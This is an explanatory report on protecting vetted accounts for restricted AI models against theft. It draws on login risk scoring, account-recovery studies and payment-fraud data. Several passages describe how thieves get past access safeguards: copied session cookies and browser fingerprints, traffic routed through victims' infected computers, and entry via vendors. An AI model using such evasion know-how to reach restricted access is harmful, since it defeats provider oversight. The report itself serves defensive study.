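Expiry hurts resellers more than intruders who use the key themselves, because selling takes time. If a buyer gets a seven-day key *d* days after the theft, the chance that it has expired is *d*/7. The average working time left, counting expired keys as zero, is (7 − *d*)²/14 days. That is about 2.6 days if the sale takes one day and 1.1 days if it takes three, by which time 43 per cent of keys have expired. A buyer would pay less for such a key, especially since nobody could tell from the key how old it was.

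Expiry also makes searching public code and apps for old keys useless, since a seven-day key in an app from last year would have expired. Developers would have a strong reason not to put such a key in an app, since the app would stop working within a week.

These averages hold only if the thief steals the key once. A thief who can still read the customer's key store will get each replacement too, so replacing keys every week achieves very little. Short-lived keys also don't limit how fast a thief can spend. Okta cites an AI testing organisation that lost $600,000 in AI credits through a stolen API key. A spending cap would have limited that loss, however long the key lasted.

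### Recovery, promises and other ways in

A strong login protects an account only if account recovery is equally strong, because a thief can pretend to be an owner who has lost their keys. Advanced Account Security turns off recovery by email and text message, so taking over the owner's mailbox or phone number isn't enough to get in. The owner gets single-use recovery keys instead, and the account stays locked for 48 hours after one is entered. OpenAI's support staff can't change the login methods or shorten the wait, so a thief can't talk them into it.

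A thief can still copy recovery keys, for instance from a photo or a text file. The 48-hour wait gives an owner who can still log in some time to notice, but the help pages don't mention a warning when recovery starts. Honest customers who lose all their keys may also lose their accounts for good. For company accounts, recovery is usually up to the employer's help desk, which neither AI provider controls.

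Many of the other requirements rely on customers' promises. "Attestation" has two meanings here. A hardware key attests to its model by sending a signature that OpenAI can check, while an organisation attests to Anthropic by stating that it uses phishing-resistant login, company devices and background checks. Anthropic can see when an API key expires, but it can't easily see how a customer's staff log in to their own company's systems or who owns their laptops.

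An honest statement can also become false without the customer knowing. The Russian espionage group that used genuine sign-in pages also used AI to automate registering its own devices in victims' systems. To an organisation that relied on a list of registered devices, the group's computers would have looked like company computers.

Customers can also reach the same models through other companies' systems. Anthropic offers vetted access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud accounts and some third-party platforms, but its guide describes the automatic check on keys only for the Console. For most linked cloud accounts, Anthropic tells customers to turn on the tier, and a thief who takes over one of these accounts may not need an Anthropic login. OpenAI also offers Daybreak through Amazon, though it lists GPT-5.6 Cyber there, not the newer GPT-6 Cyber. Contractors are another way in, and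 a hardware key on every customer's account would not have stopped the group that reportedly reached Mythos Preview through a vendor's systems.

### When the malware stays on the owner's computer

Tying a login session to one device protects against a thief who copies the session and uses it elsewhere. *Device Bound Session Credentials*, from the web standards body W3C, targets this threat. Malware that stays on the victim's computer can still use the browser itself or route the thief's requests through the victim's connection, because the chip that answers the security challenges is in that computer.

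Login is also a weak point. The browser creates a new key pair for each session and, to protect customers' privacy, doesn't send the site proof of what kind of device holds the private key. The site therefore can't confirm that the key is in a chip, as OpenAI can when a member registers a hardware key. Ackerman and colleagues are working on a way to tie sessions to a key the site already trusts, such as a hardware security key.

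Device binding still makes the thief's work harder. A thief who has to work through the victim's computer loses access when the owner switches it off or cleans it, and security software has more time to find the malware. The thief also can't sell a copied session, though they could still sell access to the infected machine. Only Anthropic's highest tier, Specialized Access, explicitly requires malware protection on users' devices. Without it, a thief using an infected computer can send requests from the right device and an approved address, with a valid proof. The provider can then distinguish those requests from the owner's only by what the thief asks for and how.

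## How well do ordinary online services spot an impostor in a user's account?

Email providers and phone companies have been looking for impostors among their customers for much longer than AI companies, and some have published their results. They can't rely on a second factor for everyone, because most people don't set one up. *Pump Up Password Security!* (Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2022) gives adoption rates of 2.5 per cent at Twitter and about 4 per cent at Facebook. Several large services therefore use risk-based authentication, which asks for more proof only when a login looks odd.

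Login checks stop nearly all bulk attacks that use stolen passwords. They work less well against a thief who imitates the owner, and a thief with a copied session may never face them.

### How a login gets its risk score

Wiefling, Lo Iacono and Dürmuth (2020), in *Is This Really You?*, noted that services don't disclose how they score logins. But judging by how Google, Amazon and LinkedIn behave, they have used something like a formula that Freeman and colleagues published in 2016. With two features, the country and the browser, it looks like this:

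score = [p(country) ÷ p(country | owner)] × [p(browser) ÷ p(browser | owner)] × [p(account | attack) ÷ p(account | normal use)]

Here p(country) is the share of all users' logins that come from the same country as this one, and p(country | owner) is the share of the owner's past logins that do. The browser terms work the same way, and a service can add more features. A high ratio means a stranger would be more likely than the owner to log in like this. A rare browser that the owner always uses is strong evidence that the owner is logging in, while a popular browser is weaker evidence because a stranger could easily have the same one.

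Suppose somebody has stolen a password and logs in from abroad with their own browser. These invented numbers compare that login with one in which the thief has copied the owner's browser profile and found a connection in the owner's country:

| Login | Country | Browser | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief abroad, own browser | 0.02 ÷ 0.001 = 20 | 0.3 ÷ 0.01 = 30 | 600 |
| Thief with copied browser profile and local connection | 0.4 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.42 | 0.3 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.33 | about 0.14 |

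If the owner has never logged in from the foreign country, the service has to use a small number such as 0.001 in place of zero to avoid dividing by zero. If it asks for more proof whenever the score is above 10, it will challenge the thief abroad but let in the thief with the copied profile. A threshold low enough to catch the second thief would also challenge the owner, whose login from home has the same score of 0.14.

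The example leaves out the last part of the formula, which depends on the account, not the login. If attackers are equally likely to pick any account, this part equals the average number of logins per user divided by this user's number of logins. In the data Wiefling and colleagues used, the average was 3.8, so an account with 38 logins would have its score cut to a tenth. The cut applies to the owner and the thief alike, so with one threshold for everybody, a thief would get into a busy account more easily than a quiet one. In their 2022 study, Wiefling and colleagues tested a threshold that falls as an account's history grows. It interrupted users less often while blocking the same share of attackers.

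### A year of logins at a Norwegian phone company

The study examined the login service of Telenor, a Norwegian telecommunications company whose customers log in to reach their bills and cloud storage. Between February 2020 and February 2021, the service recorded 31.3 million login attempts on the accounts of 3.3 million users. About 12.5 million attempts succeeded, and the company's security team identified 87 of those as account takeovers.

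Wiefling and colleagues replayed the real logins in order and worked out which ones the formula would have flagged for more proof. They tested it on four kinds of attacker, all of whom had the right password. The first logged in from random places around the world. The second used an address in the victim's country and a popular browser. The third also used an address in the victim's country, along with the browsers and addresses that appeared most often in failed logins. For the fourth, they replayed the 87 real takeovers.

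The table shows the share of attackers that the formula blocked, depending on how often it interrupted a typical user with twelve past logins.

| Attacker | One login in 12 interrupted | One in 6 | One in 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random places around the world | 98% | 99% | 99.5% |
| Victim's country, popular browser | 90% | 98% | 99% |
| Victim's country, common attack addresses and browsers | 90% | 98% | 99% |
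| The 87 real takeovers | not reported | 78% | not reported |

The formula did much worse on the real thieves than on the simulated ones. When it interrupted one login in six, it caught 68 of the 87 real thieves, or 78 per cent. To catch four more, the service would have had to interrupt more than half of all logins, and to catch 90 per cent it would have had to interrupt every login. The simulated attackers were probably too easy to catch, because none of them used the victim's own browser or address. Even the 78 per cent may be too high, since the security team could supply only the takeovers it had noticed, and a thief who imitates the owner well is harder to notice.

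The formula is still useful because most attackers don't try very hard. Of the attacks that Wiefling and colleagues identified, 97 per cent came from a country other than the victim's.

If the service had interrupted one successful login in six, it would have stopped about two million logins to catch 68 thieves, or roughly 30,000 for each thief. That may be acceptable when the interruption is a code that takes a few seconds to type, but suspending the account each time would be absurd. A score like this can therefore justify asking users for further proof of identity, but not much more.

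With the formula set to block 99 per cent of attackers from the victim's country, daily users had to give more proof at every fourth login, while people who logged in weekly or less often had to do so almost every time, because their browsers and addresses had more time to change between visits. The checks also need past logins to compare with. Eight were enough to block 99.5 per cent of the third kind of attacker while asking a typical user for proof less often than every second login, but the service as a whole had to keep between six months and a year of login data. Deleting the data sooner would protect customers' privacy, but the service would then ask daily users for proof almost every time.

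Small design choices had large effects. A simpler method, which only looks for exact matches with the user's past logins, blocked either 96 or 53 per cent of attackers with popular browsers in the victim's country, depending on a tiny change in the threshold. Adding data about past attacks made the formula worse at recognising most attackers, because many thieves use popular browsers and honest people with the same browsers began to look suspicious.

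### When the thief copies the browser

In *Phish in Sheep's Clothing*, Lin, Ilia and colleagues (2022) tested how well a thief can pass as the victim using copied browser details, like those that Genesis Market sold. Many sites can recognise a browser by its fingerprint, a set of details such as the screen size, the installed fonts and the way the computer draws a test image. Any other site the user visits can collect most of the same details.

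Lin and colleagues examined 300 popular websites that collected fingerprints and offered a second factor. Only 16 used the fingerprint to recognise a returning device, but these included two of the four banks and four of the eight tax services in the sample. The researchers opened accounts on the 16 sites, copied the fingerprint of the computer they normally used, and presented it from another computer. This defeated the checks at ten sites. Nine did not require a second factor, and the tenth did not email the owner about a login from a new device.

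The six sites that resisted impersonation all accepted only internet addresses that the owner had used before. Five others checked the address less strictly. Two of them accepted any address in the same city, and the researchers misled the other three about where the connection came from. Requiring an exact address match therefore protects accounts much better than a fingerprint does, but honest customers face more questions when they travel or their internet provider changes their address. It also fails when the thief routes traffic through the victim's infected computer.

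The other 284 sites recognised a device by a cookie. Copying the device's fingerprint doesn't help a thief on those sites, but infostealers copy cookies, probably including the ones that let a device skip the second factor.

The researchers looked at only 16 sites, which they chose because the sites seemed likely to use fingerprints, so ten out of 16 is not a failure rate for the whole web. Real phishers were also less thorough than the researchers. In the most recent of three collections of phishing pages, 91 per cent of those whose code the team could analyse gathered some browser details, but most didn't gather all the details they would need. Pages imitating certain financial companies were an exception, and their number was growing.

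Wiefling and colleagues propose measuring how long a signal takes to travel from the service to the user's device and back, which is harder to fake than an IP address. A thief can rent an IP address in the victim's city, but the signal still has to travel to the thief's computer. The researchers found that this measurement could replace the IP address in the risk score, so an impostor would need a device in the right area.

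### Which kinds of theft lead to a takeover

*Data Breaches, Phishing, or Malware?* (Thomas, Li and colleagues, 2017), a Google study, compared what happens to accounts after different kinds of password theft. From March 2016 to March 2017, the team collected 1.9 billion usernames and passwords from data breaches, and identified 12.4 million potential victims of phishing and 788,000 potential victims of keyloggers, which are programs that record what a person types. The team then checked which stolen passwords still opened the victim's Google account, and compared how often thieves took over those accounts with the rate for a random sample of Google accounts.

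| Source of the password | Share that still opened the Google account | Odds of a takeover, compared with a random account |
|---|---|---|
| Breach at another company | 6.9% | 12 times |
| Keylogger | 11.9% | 39 times |
| Phishing page | 24.8% | 463 times |

A valid password was therefore far from enough to get into an account, because Google was already scoring logins and a thief with a password from a breach usually knew nothing else about the victim. Phishing pages can collect other details too. About 83 per cent of the phishing kits in the study collected the victim's location, 18 per cent a phone number and 16 per cent details of the device.

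Thomas and colleagues think this extra information partly explains why phishing was so much more dangerous. It can't be the whole explanation, because 68 per cent of the keyloggers collected device details and 74 per cent collected locations, yet their victims had much lower odds of a takeover than phishing victims did. Phishers may have been more interested in Google accounts, or quicker to use them. The odds for keylogger victims are also less certain, because they are based on only 192 accounts with valid passwords.

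Keyloggers are the closest thing in the study to modern infostealers, but the figure of 39 times probably understates the danger from infostealers. The keyloggers mainly collected passwords, and the researchers' list of stolen data doesn't include session cookies, which would have let thieves skip Google's login checks.

### What each challenge stops

When a login looks suspicious, Google asks for more proof of identity, and how well this works depends heavily on the kind of proof. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) uses Google's records from early 2018 to examine how real attackers fared against these challenges. It covers 300,000 challenges to automated bots, 50,867 to people using phished passwords, and 453 to attackers targeting 214 specific victims. A challenge counted as successful if the attacker failed or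 abandoned it.

| Challenge | Bots stopped | Phishers stopped | Targeted attackers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the login on a phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Enter a code from a text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Enter a code sent to a backup email address | 100% | 92% | too few cases |
| Name the phone number on the account | 100% | 26% | 50% |
| Name the backup email address | 73% | 68% | 79% |
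| Say where the last login took place | 100% | 10% | too few cases |

Bots failed almost every check except naming the backup email address, which they could often find in breached data. Phishers did well on questions that a phishing page can also ask the victim. Approving a login on a phone worked better than a texted code, probably because the phone shows what device is trying to log in and where it is, which gives the victim a chance to notice something is wrong.

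The figures for targeted attackers are much less precise. The 50 per cent for naming a phone number could be off by 20 points either way, and the 79 per cent for naming an email address by 26. Hardware keys stopped both targeted attacks on accounts that used them, but two attacks are too few to draw a firm conclusion from. However, *New research*, a summary on Google's security blog (Thomas and Moscicki, 2019), adds that no users who relied only on security keys fell victim to targeted phishing during the investigation.

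Targeted attacks are the best guide to what the owner of a vetted AI account may face. Thomas and Moscicki describe groups that charged about $750 to break into a chosen account and kept trying for a month or more if the victim didn't fall for the first email. They estimated that only one user in a million faced this kind of attack. A security researcher with access to a restricted model is presumably at greater risk than the average Gmail user, and $750 is not much for a criminal who wants that access.

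The challenges also stopped many honest users at first. To measure this, Google challenged a random sample of users on devices or networks it already recognised, where it would normally have asked nothing. Only 45 per cent passed when asked for a texted code, and 35 per cent when asked to approve the login on a phone. Some users failed because they didn't try, since they could skip the challenge after five seconds. But Thomas and Moscicki report that 38 per cent of users didn't have their phone with them. Over 97 per cent of users still got into their accounts within a short time, slightly more than the share who did so with just a password.

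Over the whole study period, Google kept phishers out of 92 per cent of the accounts they tried to enter, a lower rate than its best challenges achieved. Some victims had no phone on the account, so Google had to ask a weaker question. Attackers could also try several times, and Google didn't challenge a phisher who had already got in once.

Under the risk formula, a thief who gets in once can get in again much more easily. Suppose the owner in the example had logged in 20 times before the thief abroad got past the challenge by tricking the owner into revealing a code. The service now counts the thief's login as part of the owner's history, so one login in 21 comes from the foreign country, and the country's ratio falls from 20 to 0.02 ÷ (1/21), or 0.42. The browser's ratio falls from 30 to 6.3. On the next visit, the thief scores about 2.6 instead of 600 and gets in without a challenge.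 A service could avoid this by waiting some days before adding an unusual login to the history, but honest owners with new laptops would face more challenges in the meantime.

### What hijackers do once they are inside

A provider that misses the thief at login may have very little time to react. *Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion* (Bursztein, Benko and colleagues, 2014) studied criminals who broke into Google accounts by hand between 2011 and 2014. To measure how fast they worked, the team entered 200 fake logins into phishing pages. Hijackers tried 20 per cent of the accounts within half an hour and half within seven hours.

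Once inside a real account, hijackers took three minutes on average to decide whether it was worth exploiting, mostly by searching the mailbox. Their most common searches were "wire transfer" and "bank". If the account looked promising, they spent another 15 to 20 minutes looking for ways to make money from it. They usually emailed the victim's contacts, claiming to have been mugged abroad and to need a loan.

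Five hijackers whom Google tracked kept office hours, starting at the same time each day, taking the same one-hour lunch break and mostly staying idle at weekends. They avoided attention by trying fewer than ten accounts a day on average from each internet address.

Hijackers' regular habits could give them away. Bursztein and colleagues suggest building a model of what hijackers do in the first few minutes and comparing each user's activity with it. A webmail service can do this because thieves who want money look for the same few things. The approach would need a very low false-alarm rate, though, because Google saw only about nine of these hijackings a day for every million active users.

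Hijackers also adapted as Google changed its defences. In 2011, hijackers who changed a victim's password also deleted the victim's emails in 46 per cent of cases, to make it harder for the victim to warn their contacts. After Google let victims restore deleted messages, the share fell to 1.6 per cent within about a year.

Many hijackers of Google accounts had to choose between staying hidden and locking the owner out, which gave them time but alerted both the owner and Google. In the 2012 sample, 26 per cent of the hijacked accounts had a changed reply address that sent contacts' answers to the thief, and 15 per cent had a forwarding rule. A thief who only wants to use an AI model through somebody's account has no contacts to deceive and little reason to lock the owner out. Google often learned of a hijacking when the owner couldn't get in, a warning that an AI provider would get less often.

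Over the next 60 days, hijackers broke into the accounts of the victim's contacts 36 times as often as into those of a random sample of users. If the same holds for AI accounts, a provider that finds that a researcher's account has been hijacked should also look closely at the accounts of the researcher's colleagues.

### Checks when an owner asks to get back in

Thieves also try to get in through account recovery. During recovery, Google sometimes accepted weaker proof than at login, such as the date the user opened the account. To compensate, it asked several questions in a row and refused recovery attempts from devices or networks it considered risky.

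Asking for the account's creation date stopped 91 per cent of phishers, and asking a security question stopped 93 per cent. Doerfler and colleagues explain that victims couldn't remember the answers, so they gave the phishers wrong ones. When phishers did give a creation date, it was wrong 70 per cent of the time. These questions will also keep out owners who have forgotten the answers.

Owners recovered stolen accounts much more often when they had registered a phone number or backup email address. Bursztein and colleagues found that 81 per cent of victims with a registered phone number got their accounts back by text message, and 75 per cent of those with a backup address did so by email. When Google had to rely on security questions or a human reviewer, the rate was 14 per cent.

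OpenAI customers who use Advanced Account Security give up the two methods that worked best for Google's users. If they also lose their recovery keys, they are probably worse off than the Google users who had to rely on security questions.

Getting an account back can also take a long time. Half of the 5,000 recovered accounts that Bursztein and colleagues examined were back with their owners in less than 13 hours, but Thomas and colleagues found a median of 168 days for accounts that Google had locked after a hijacking. Only about 70 per cent of those owners passed the recovery checks. The times probably differ because the studies chose different accounts. Many owners in the later study didn't know that anything had happened, and Google had no other way to reach some of them. A provider that wants to reach a vetted customer quickly should therefore collect a second contact in advance, ideally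 one that a thief who controls the main mailbox can't read.

Thieves hijacked only 2 per cent of the recovered accounts again in the same year, which suggests that a new password was usually enough. It may not be enough for somebody whose computer is still infected.

### A copied session can avoid all of these checks

Nearly all of this research concerns thieves who had a password and had to log in. The Telenor study scored logins, Google's challenges appeared when somebody signed in or tried to recover an account, and all ten sites that Lin and colleagues fooled were evaluating logins. A thief who uses a copied session cookie doesn't have to log in, so the high success rates don't measure how often a service would stop that kind of thief.

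There is much less evidence on copied sessions. In a large study cited by Lin and colleagues, Drakonakis and colleagues found only one website where extra checks kept them out of an account when they had its cookies. Lin's team tested a site with such checks, a provider of web infrastructure, by moving their own cookies to another computer. The site refused them because both the browser and the internet address had changed. Copying the browser's details satisfied one check, but the site still required an address that the owner had used before.

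When the researchers repeated the test later, the company had removed both checks, and the copied cookies worked from any device and any address. They didn't learn why, but customers may have complained about having to sign in again whenever they changed networks. A customer who had read about the earlier test could not have known that the protection was gone.

Newer work on stolen sessions mostly confirms that the gap remains. Patten (2025), in a paper for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, demonstrates it for applications that require multi-factor login. Okta notes that encrypting a login token doesn't close the gap, because a thief could send an unexpired token back to the service without decrypting it and get into the account.

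Patten suggests putting decoy session cookies where thieves will find them. An honest user has no reason to use a decoy, so if somebody tries one, the service can be fairly sure that a thief has copied the cookies. This avoids the false alarms that make risk scores awkward. But it only works if the thief tries the decoy, and a thief who picks out a single AI session from the stolen data might never do so.

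A service could also calculate a risk score for every request instead of every login. This would catch a thief who uses a copied cookie on an unfamiliar computer in another country. It would also produce many more false alarms, because users send many requests per login. If a researcher sends 200 requests a day and the check is wrong once in a thousand, it would interrupt them about every five days. An infostealer can also collect browser details from the computer it takes the cookie from, so the thief may be able to copy those too. The internet address would then be the main obstacle, as it was in Lin's tests.

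Google watches accounts after login. When it concludes that somebody has hijacked one, it ends all open sessions and blocks new logins until the owner proves who they are. Thomas and colleagues report that these alarms were almost never wrong, but they don't know how many hijackings Google missed. Missed hijackings seem to be a usual consequence of locking an account instead of asking the user a question, since the provider has to wait until it is nearly certain.

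Stolen API keys are even further from what these studies measured, because a program using a key never logs in and often has no browser to recognise. The program may also move between cloud servers for ordinary reasons, so a new IP address is weaker evidence of theft than it would be for a person. A provider therefore can't expect the success rates from Google and Telenor to carry over to stolen keys, which most of the known thieves of AI access used.

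## What does payment fraud show about checking the person and checking the payment?

A thief can use a stolen card number, like a stolen API key, without logging in to the owner's account, and the owner gets the bill. Banks therefore check each payment as well as the person making it. European law makes them report their fraud figures, so there is better evidence on how well these checks work than there is for checks on AI accounts.

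### One online card payment

Suppose a customer buys shoes online for €120. She enters her card number, expiry date and security code. The shop can then use 3-D Secure, a system that sends details of the purchase and her device to the issuer, the bank that gave her the card. The issuer either lets the payment continue or asks her to prove who she is, usually by approving the purchase in her banking app. European law normally requires this proof, a form of multi-factor authentication that it calls strong customer authentication.

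The shop next asks the issuer to authorise the payment. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes the checks that follow, based on the system of a payment company the researchers worked with. The first checks confirm that the card is active, the balance covers the purchase and the amount is within the spending limit. Blocking rules then refuse plainly fraudulent payments. The real rules are confidential, but the paper gives an invented example that refuses any internet payment to an unsecured website. A refused payment doesn't deactivate the card.

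The real-time check has to happen while the customer waits, which leaves about a tenth of a second, according to *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2022). Banks don't want to turn away honest customers, so they set this check to refuse only the clearest cases, and it misses much of the fraud.

A slower check compares completed payments with the customer's past payments, such as how much she usually spends and where she last shopped. One rule might give a very high fraud score to a payment made on a different continent less than an hour after the previous one. A statistical model adds its own score. Investigators phone the customers with the most suspicious payments and immediately block the card of anyone who doesn't recognise one.

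| Check | What it depends on | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|
| Card number and security code | Whether the buyer has the card's details | Identity-based |
| 3-D Secure | How unusual the purchase looks, then whether the buyer can prove who she is | Behavioural, then identity-based |
| Balance and spending limit | The amount | Behavioural |
| Blocking rules | The payment itself | Behavioural |
| Scoring after the payment | How far the payment departs from her habits | Behavioural |
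| Phone call from an investigator | Whether the real customer recognises the payment | Identity-based |

3-D Secure works like the risk-scored logins at Google and Telenor, except that the card issuer scores a single purchase instead of a login. For online payments, European rules also require an authentication code that is valid only for the amount and recipient the customer approved. A thief who intercepts the code for a shoe purchase can't use it to send €2,000 to someone else.

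### How much strong authentication helps

The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, covers the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). It reports that criminals made about 17 million of the 111 billion payments on European cards in 2024, or one in 6,500. Online and other remote purchases made up 28 per cent of card spending but 83 per cent of card fraud.

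Within the EEA, card payments without strong authentication had twice the fraud rate of payments with it. When the shop's bank was outside the EEA, payments without it had three times the fraud rate by value. Payments to banks outside the EEA, where the law may not require strong authentication, also had 17 times the fraud rate of domestic payments.

The direction of these comparisons is probably right, but they don't isolate the effect of authentication. Both groups of payments mix purchases in shops with purchases online, which are much riskier. Countries outside the EEA also differ in other ways, and banks may cooperate less across borders. For bank transfers, the fraud rate was higher with strong authentication. The EBA and ECB explain that banks require it for riskier transfers and often skip it for safe ones, such as those between a customer's own accounts.

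The exemptions are a useful test of how well a behavioural check can replace an identity check. A payment company with a low fraud rate may skip strong authentication for remote payments of up to €500 if its own analysis rates them as low-risk. Other exemptions cover small payments, and repeated payments that the customer authenticated when she set them up. The requirement does not cover payments that a merchant takes under an earlier agreement.

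| Remote card payments | Fraud as a share of value |
|---|---|
| Rated low-risk, no strong authentication | 0.08% |
| Small amount, no strong authentication | 0.11% |
| Taken by the merchant under an earlier agreement | 0.12% |
| Repeated payment, authenticated only at the start | 0.13% |
| All remote card payments | 0.091% |

The last row covers all of 2024, and the others cover its second half. The EBA and ECB note that most of the exempted groups had more fraud than the 0.033 per cent average for all card payments, and suggest that criminals aim for payments likely to be exempted. But that average includes purchases in shops. Payments rated low-risk had about the same fraud rate as other remote payments. The banks' analysis kept fraud near the usual level without authentication, but it didn't find a group of payments much safer than the rest.

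Payments that relied on an earlier check had somewhat more fraud than the average remote payment, though other differences may explain the gap. These payments resemble an AI session that begins with a hardware key and then continues on a token.

### When criminals get the real customer to pay

Authentication can't help much if the customer wants to make the payment. British banks distinguish unauthorised fraud, in which a criminal makes the payment, from authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks the customer into sending the money. These are the losses in UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the British banking industry's trade body:

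| | 2020 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised fraud | £783.8 million | £744.2 million | £703.4 million |
| Authorised push payment fraud | £420.7 million | £484.0 million | £576.4 million |

Fraud that tricked customers accounted for 35 per cent of the losses in 2020 and 45 per cent in 2025, but only 6 per cent of the cases in 2025. Banks say they stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud in 2025, a figure that depends on their own count of what they prevented.

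Losses fell to their lowest since 2020 for scams in which criminals impersonate the police or a bank, or send a company a false invoice. In these scams, the victim means to pay somebody real, so a bank can help by checking whether the name matches the account. Investment, romance, purchase and advance-fee scams all caused record losses, totalling £437 million. In these, the account does belong to the person the victim means to pay, but that person is a criminal, and the victim is likely to ignore a warning. Romance scams involve almost ten payments each on average and usually start small, so later payments look routine.

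Criminals also trick customers into giving away the one-time codes that protect their cards. UK Finance reports that they use these codes to make a purchase or to add the stolen card to a digital wallet on a phone. Adding the card to a wallet gives the criminal a credential that the bank has approved. However, UK Finance credits the codes with lowering the average loss. For remote purchase fraud, the average loss fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, while the number of cases more than doubled to 3.2 million.

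European bank transfers show the same change. Criminals manipulated the customer in 65 per cent of transfer fraud by value in 2023 and 74 per cent in 2024. With cards, criminals still issued the payment themselves in at least 90 per cent of fraud by value. The EBA (2025) said that strong authentication remained effective against the kinds of fraud it was meant to stop, and that newer fraud often exploited exemptions or the customers themselves.

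Stronger authentication is a plausible cause of this shift, but not the only one. Two thirds of the British cases began online, often with an advertisement or a post on social media, and criminals would find these useful however well banks protected logins. Victims of investment scams can also take years to realise they were defrauded, so some of the losses recorded in 2025 occurred in earlier years.

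Malware is becoming less important in British bank fraud, according to BioCatch, a company that sells behavioural detection to banks and contributed a foreword to the UK Finance report. Thieves of AI accounts still rely heavily on malware. If AI companies adopt device binding, these thieves may have to deceive customers instead. For instance, a criminal could pose as a client and hire a vetted penetration tester to attack a company that has not agreed to the test. The AI provider would see the right person on the right device, doing the kind of work it had approved.

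### How a bank learns what fraud looks like

A model that scores payments learns from past payments labelled as genuine or fraudulent. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues explain that some labels come from investigators, who phone customers to check. Others come later, from customers who dispute a charge. After a certain period, the bank assumes that any undisputed payment was genuine.

Investigators can label only a few payments. One of the researchers' two sets of online purchases contained 54 million payments over ten months, or about 180,000 a day. Roughly 0.2 per cent were fraudulent, or about 350 a day. The team assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day, so they judged the model by how many of those 100 were stolen. If 40 were, its precision was 40 per cent. If there were only 50 stolen cards that day, the highest possible precision was 50 per cent, and the model achieved four fifths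 of that.

A model can rank payments poorly overall and still choose those 100 cards well. One model in the study learned only from the investigators' recent findings. It was by far the worst at ranking all payments, but its alerts were more precise than those of models that used older, more complete data, either alone or with the recent findings. It was trained on suspicious cases, the kind it had to tell apart. Training separate models on the recent findings and the older data and averaging their scores worked better than training one model on all the data.

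Delayed labels make a model less accurate because criminals change their methods and customers change their habits. The researchers found that an ideal model, given the correct label for every payment immediately, did better on every measure than one trained on week-old labels. They simulated a sudden change by joining data from months that were not consecutive. Precision fell by 12.5 per cent for the model with old labels and by 7.7 per cent for the combined model, which also used investigators' findings.

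Banks check payments quickly but take longer to confirm fraud. In the system that Nguyen and colleagues measured, only 1 per cent of stolen cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud and 30 per cent within a day. Most took up to a week or ten days. More than 90 per cent of the cards were used again within a day, which provided more evidence. A first purchase abroad may look suspicious, but if the next few are in the same place, the owner is probably on holiday. A model that used two later payments as well as four earlier ones caught more fraud than models that used only earlier ones.

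Thieves often make many purchases quickly, before the bank blocks the card. In the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Real-world data*, a simple model trained on a week of real payments learned to look for more than 13 payments on one card within a day.

Disputes take even longer, and *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) says that payment companies commonly wait 120 days or more before they judge a fraud model's performance. The wait does end, because card issuers set a deadline for disputes, according to the research agenda *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021). That paper also finds that models trained on labelled fraud often beat models that only look for unusual behaviour, especially when an attack is already under way.

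*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) discusses systems that never receive the correct answers for the cases they reject. When a bank refuses a payment, there is no charge to dispute, so the bank may never find out that the customer was honest. A model can therefore keep refusing honest customers without the data showing the mistake.

### Deciding when to refuse

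A bank can put a price on both approving a fraudulent payment and refusing an honest one. Let *p* be the chance that a payment is fraudulent, *A* the amount, and *c* the cost of refusing an honest customer. On average, approving the payment costs the bank *p* × *A* and refusing it costs (1 − *p*) × *c*. Refusing is cheaper when *p* is greater than *c* ÷ (*A* + *c*).

If a wrong refusal costs €5, the bank should refuse a €100 payment when the chance of fraud is above 4.8 per cent, but a €20 payment only when it is above 20 per cent. A thief who makes €20 purchases can therefore look about four times as suspicious as one who makes €100 purchases before the bank should stop them. This may partly explain why British card fraud now consists of more and smaller thefts.

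The calculation is only as accurate as the bank's estimate of *p*. *PixSim* (2026) simulates fraud on instant payments. Under one of its rules for blocking payments, a noisy score led to 1,954 wrong refusals. An even noisier score led to about 423,000, because so many honest payments received the highest possible score. *PixSim* also notes that no public figure shows how accurate banks' real scores are. Outsiders can see how much criminals stole, but not how many honest customers the bank turned away.

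The score's good past performance doesn't settle how far to trust it now. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves this with two hypothetical situations in which a bank has exactly the same records. In one, all the payments it has automatically approved today will turn out to be fraudulent, and in the other none will. The bank can't tell which situation it is in, so it has to make an assumption about how quickly fraud can change.

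Deng proposes that banks check a random sample of payments, including ones the system would have approved or refused automatically, and automate only the decisions that recent checks support. In tests on three sets of financial data, which assumed that the risk stayed the same over time, 67 to 84 per cent of decisions qualified for automation. Staff still reviewed 24 to 46 per cent of all cases, partly because the random checks added work. With too few checks, automation took longer to begin.

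### Who bears the loss

Card fraud gets this much attention partly because the law stops banks from passing all the losses on to customers. In the United States, the Truth in Lending Act limits a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act sets the limit for debit cards at $50 if the customer reports a lost card within two business days of noticing, and up to $500 after that. A customer who doesn't report unauthorised transfers within 60 days of receiving the statement can lose everything stolen after that time. The law generally doesn't cover customers who are tricked into sending the money themselves.

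Card networks' rules divide the remaining losses between the issuer and the shop. The shop usually pays for fraud on an online purchase, but the issuer usually pays if the buyer passed a 3-D Secure check. Shops can therefore choose between the risk of fraud and the risk that customers will abandon a purchase when asked to prove their identity. In 2015, the American networks tried to speed up the move to chip cards by assigning losses from counterfeit cards to whichever side had not yet adopted chips.

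The EU relies on both a legal requirement for strong authentication and rules on liability. Customers owe at most €50 if a thief uses a lost or stolen card, unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. They owe nothing if their bank didn't require strong authentication, unless they took part in the fraud. A payment company that uses an exemption from the requirement takes on the liability, so it has a reason to check first that its scoring works.

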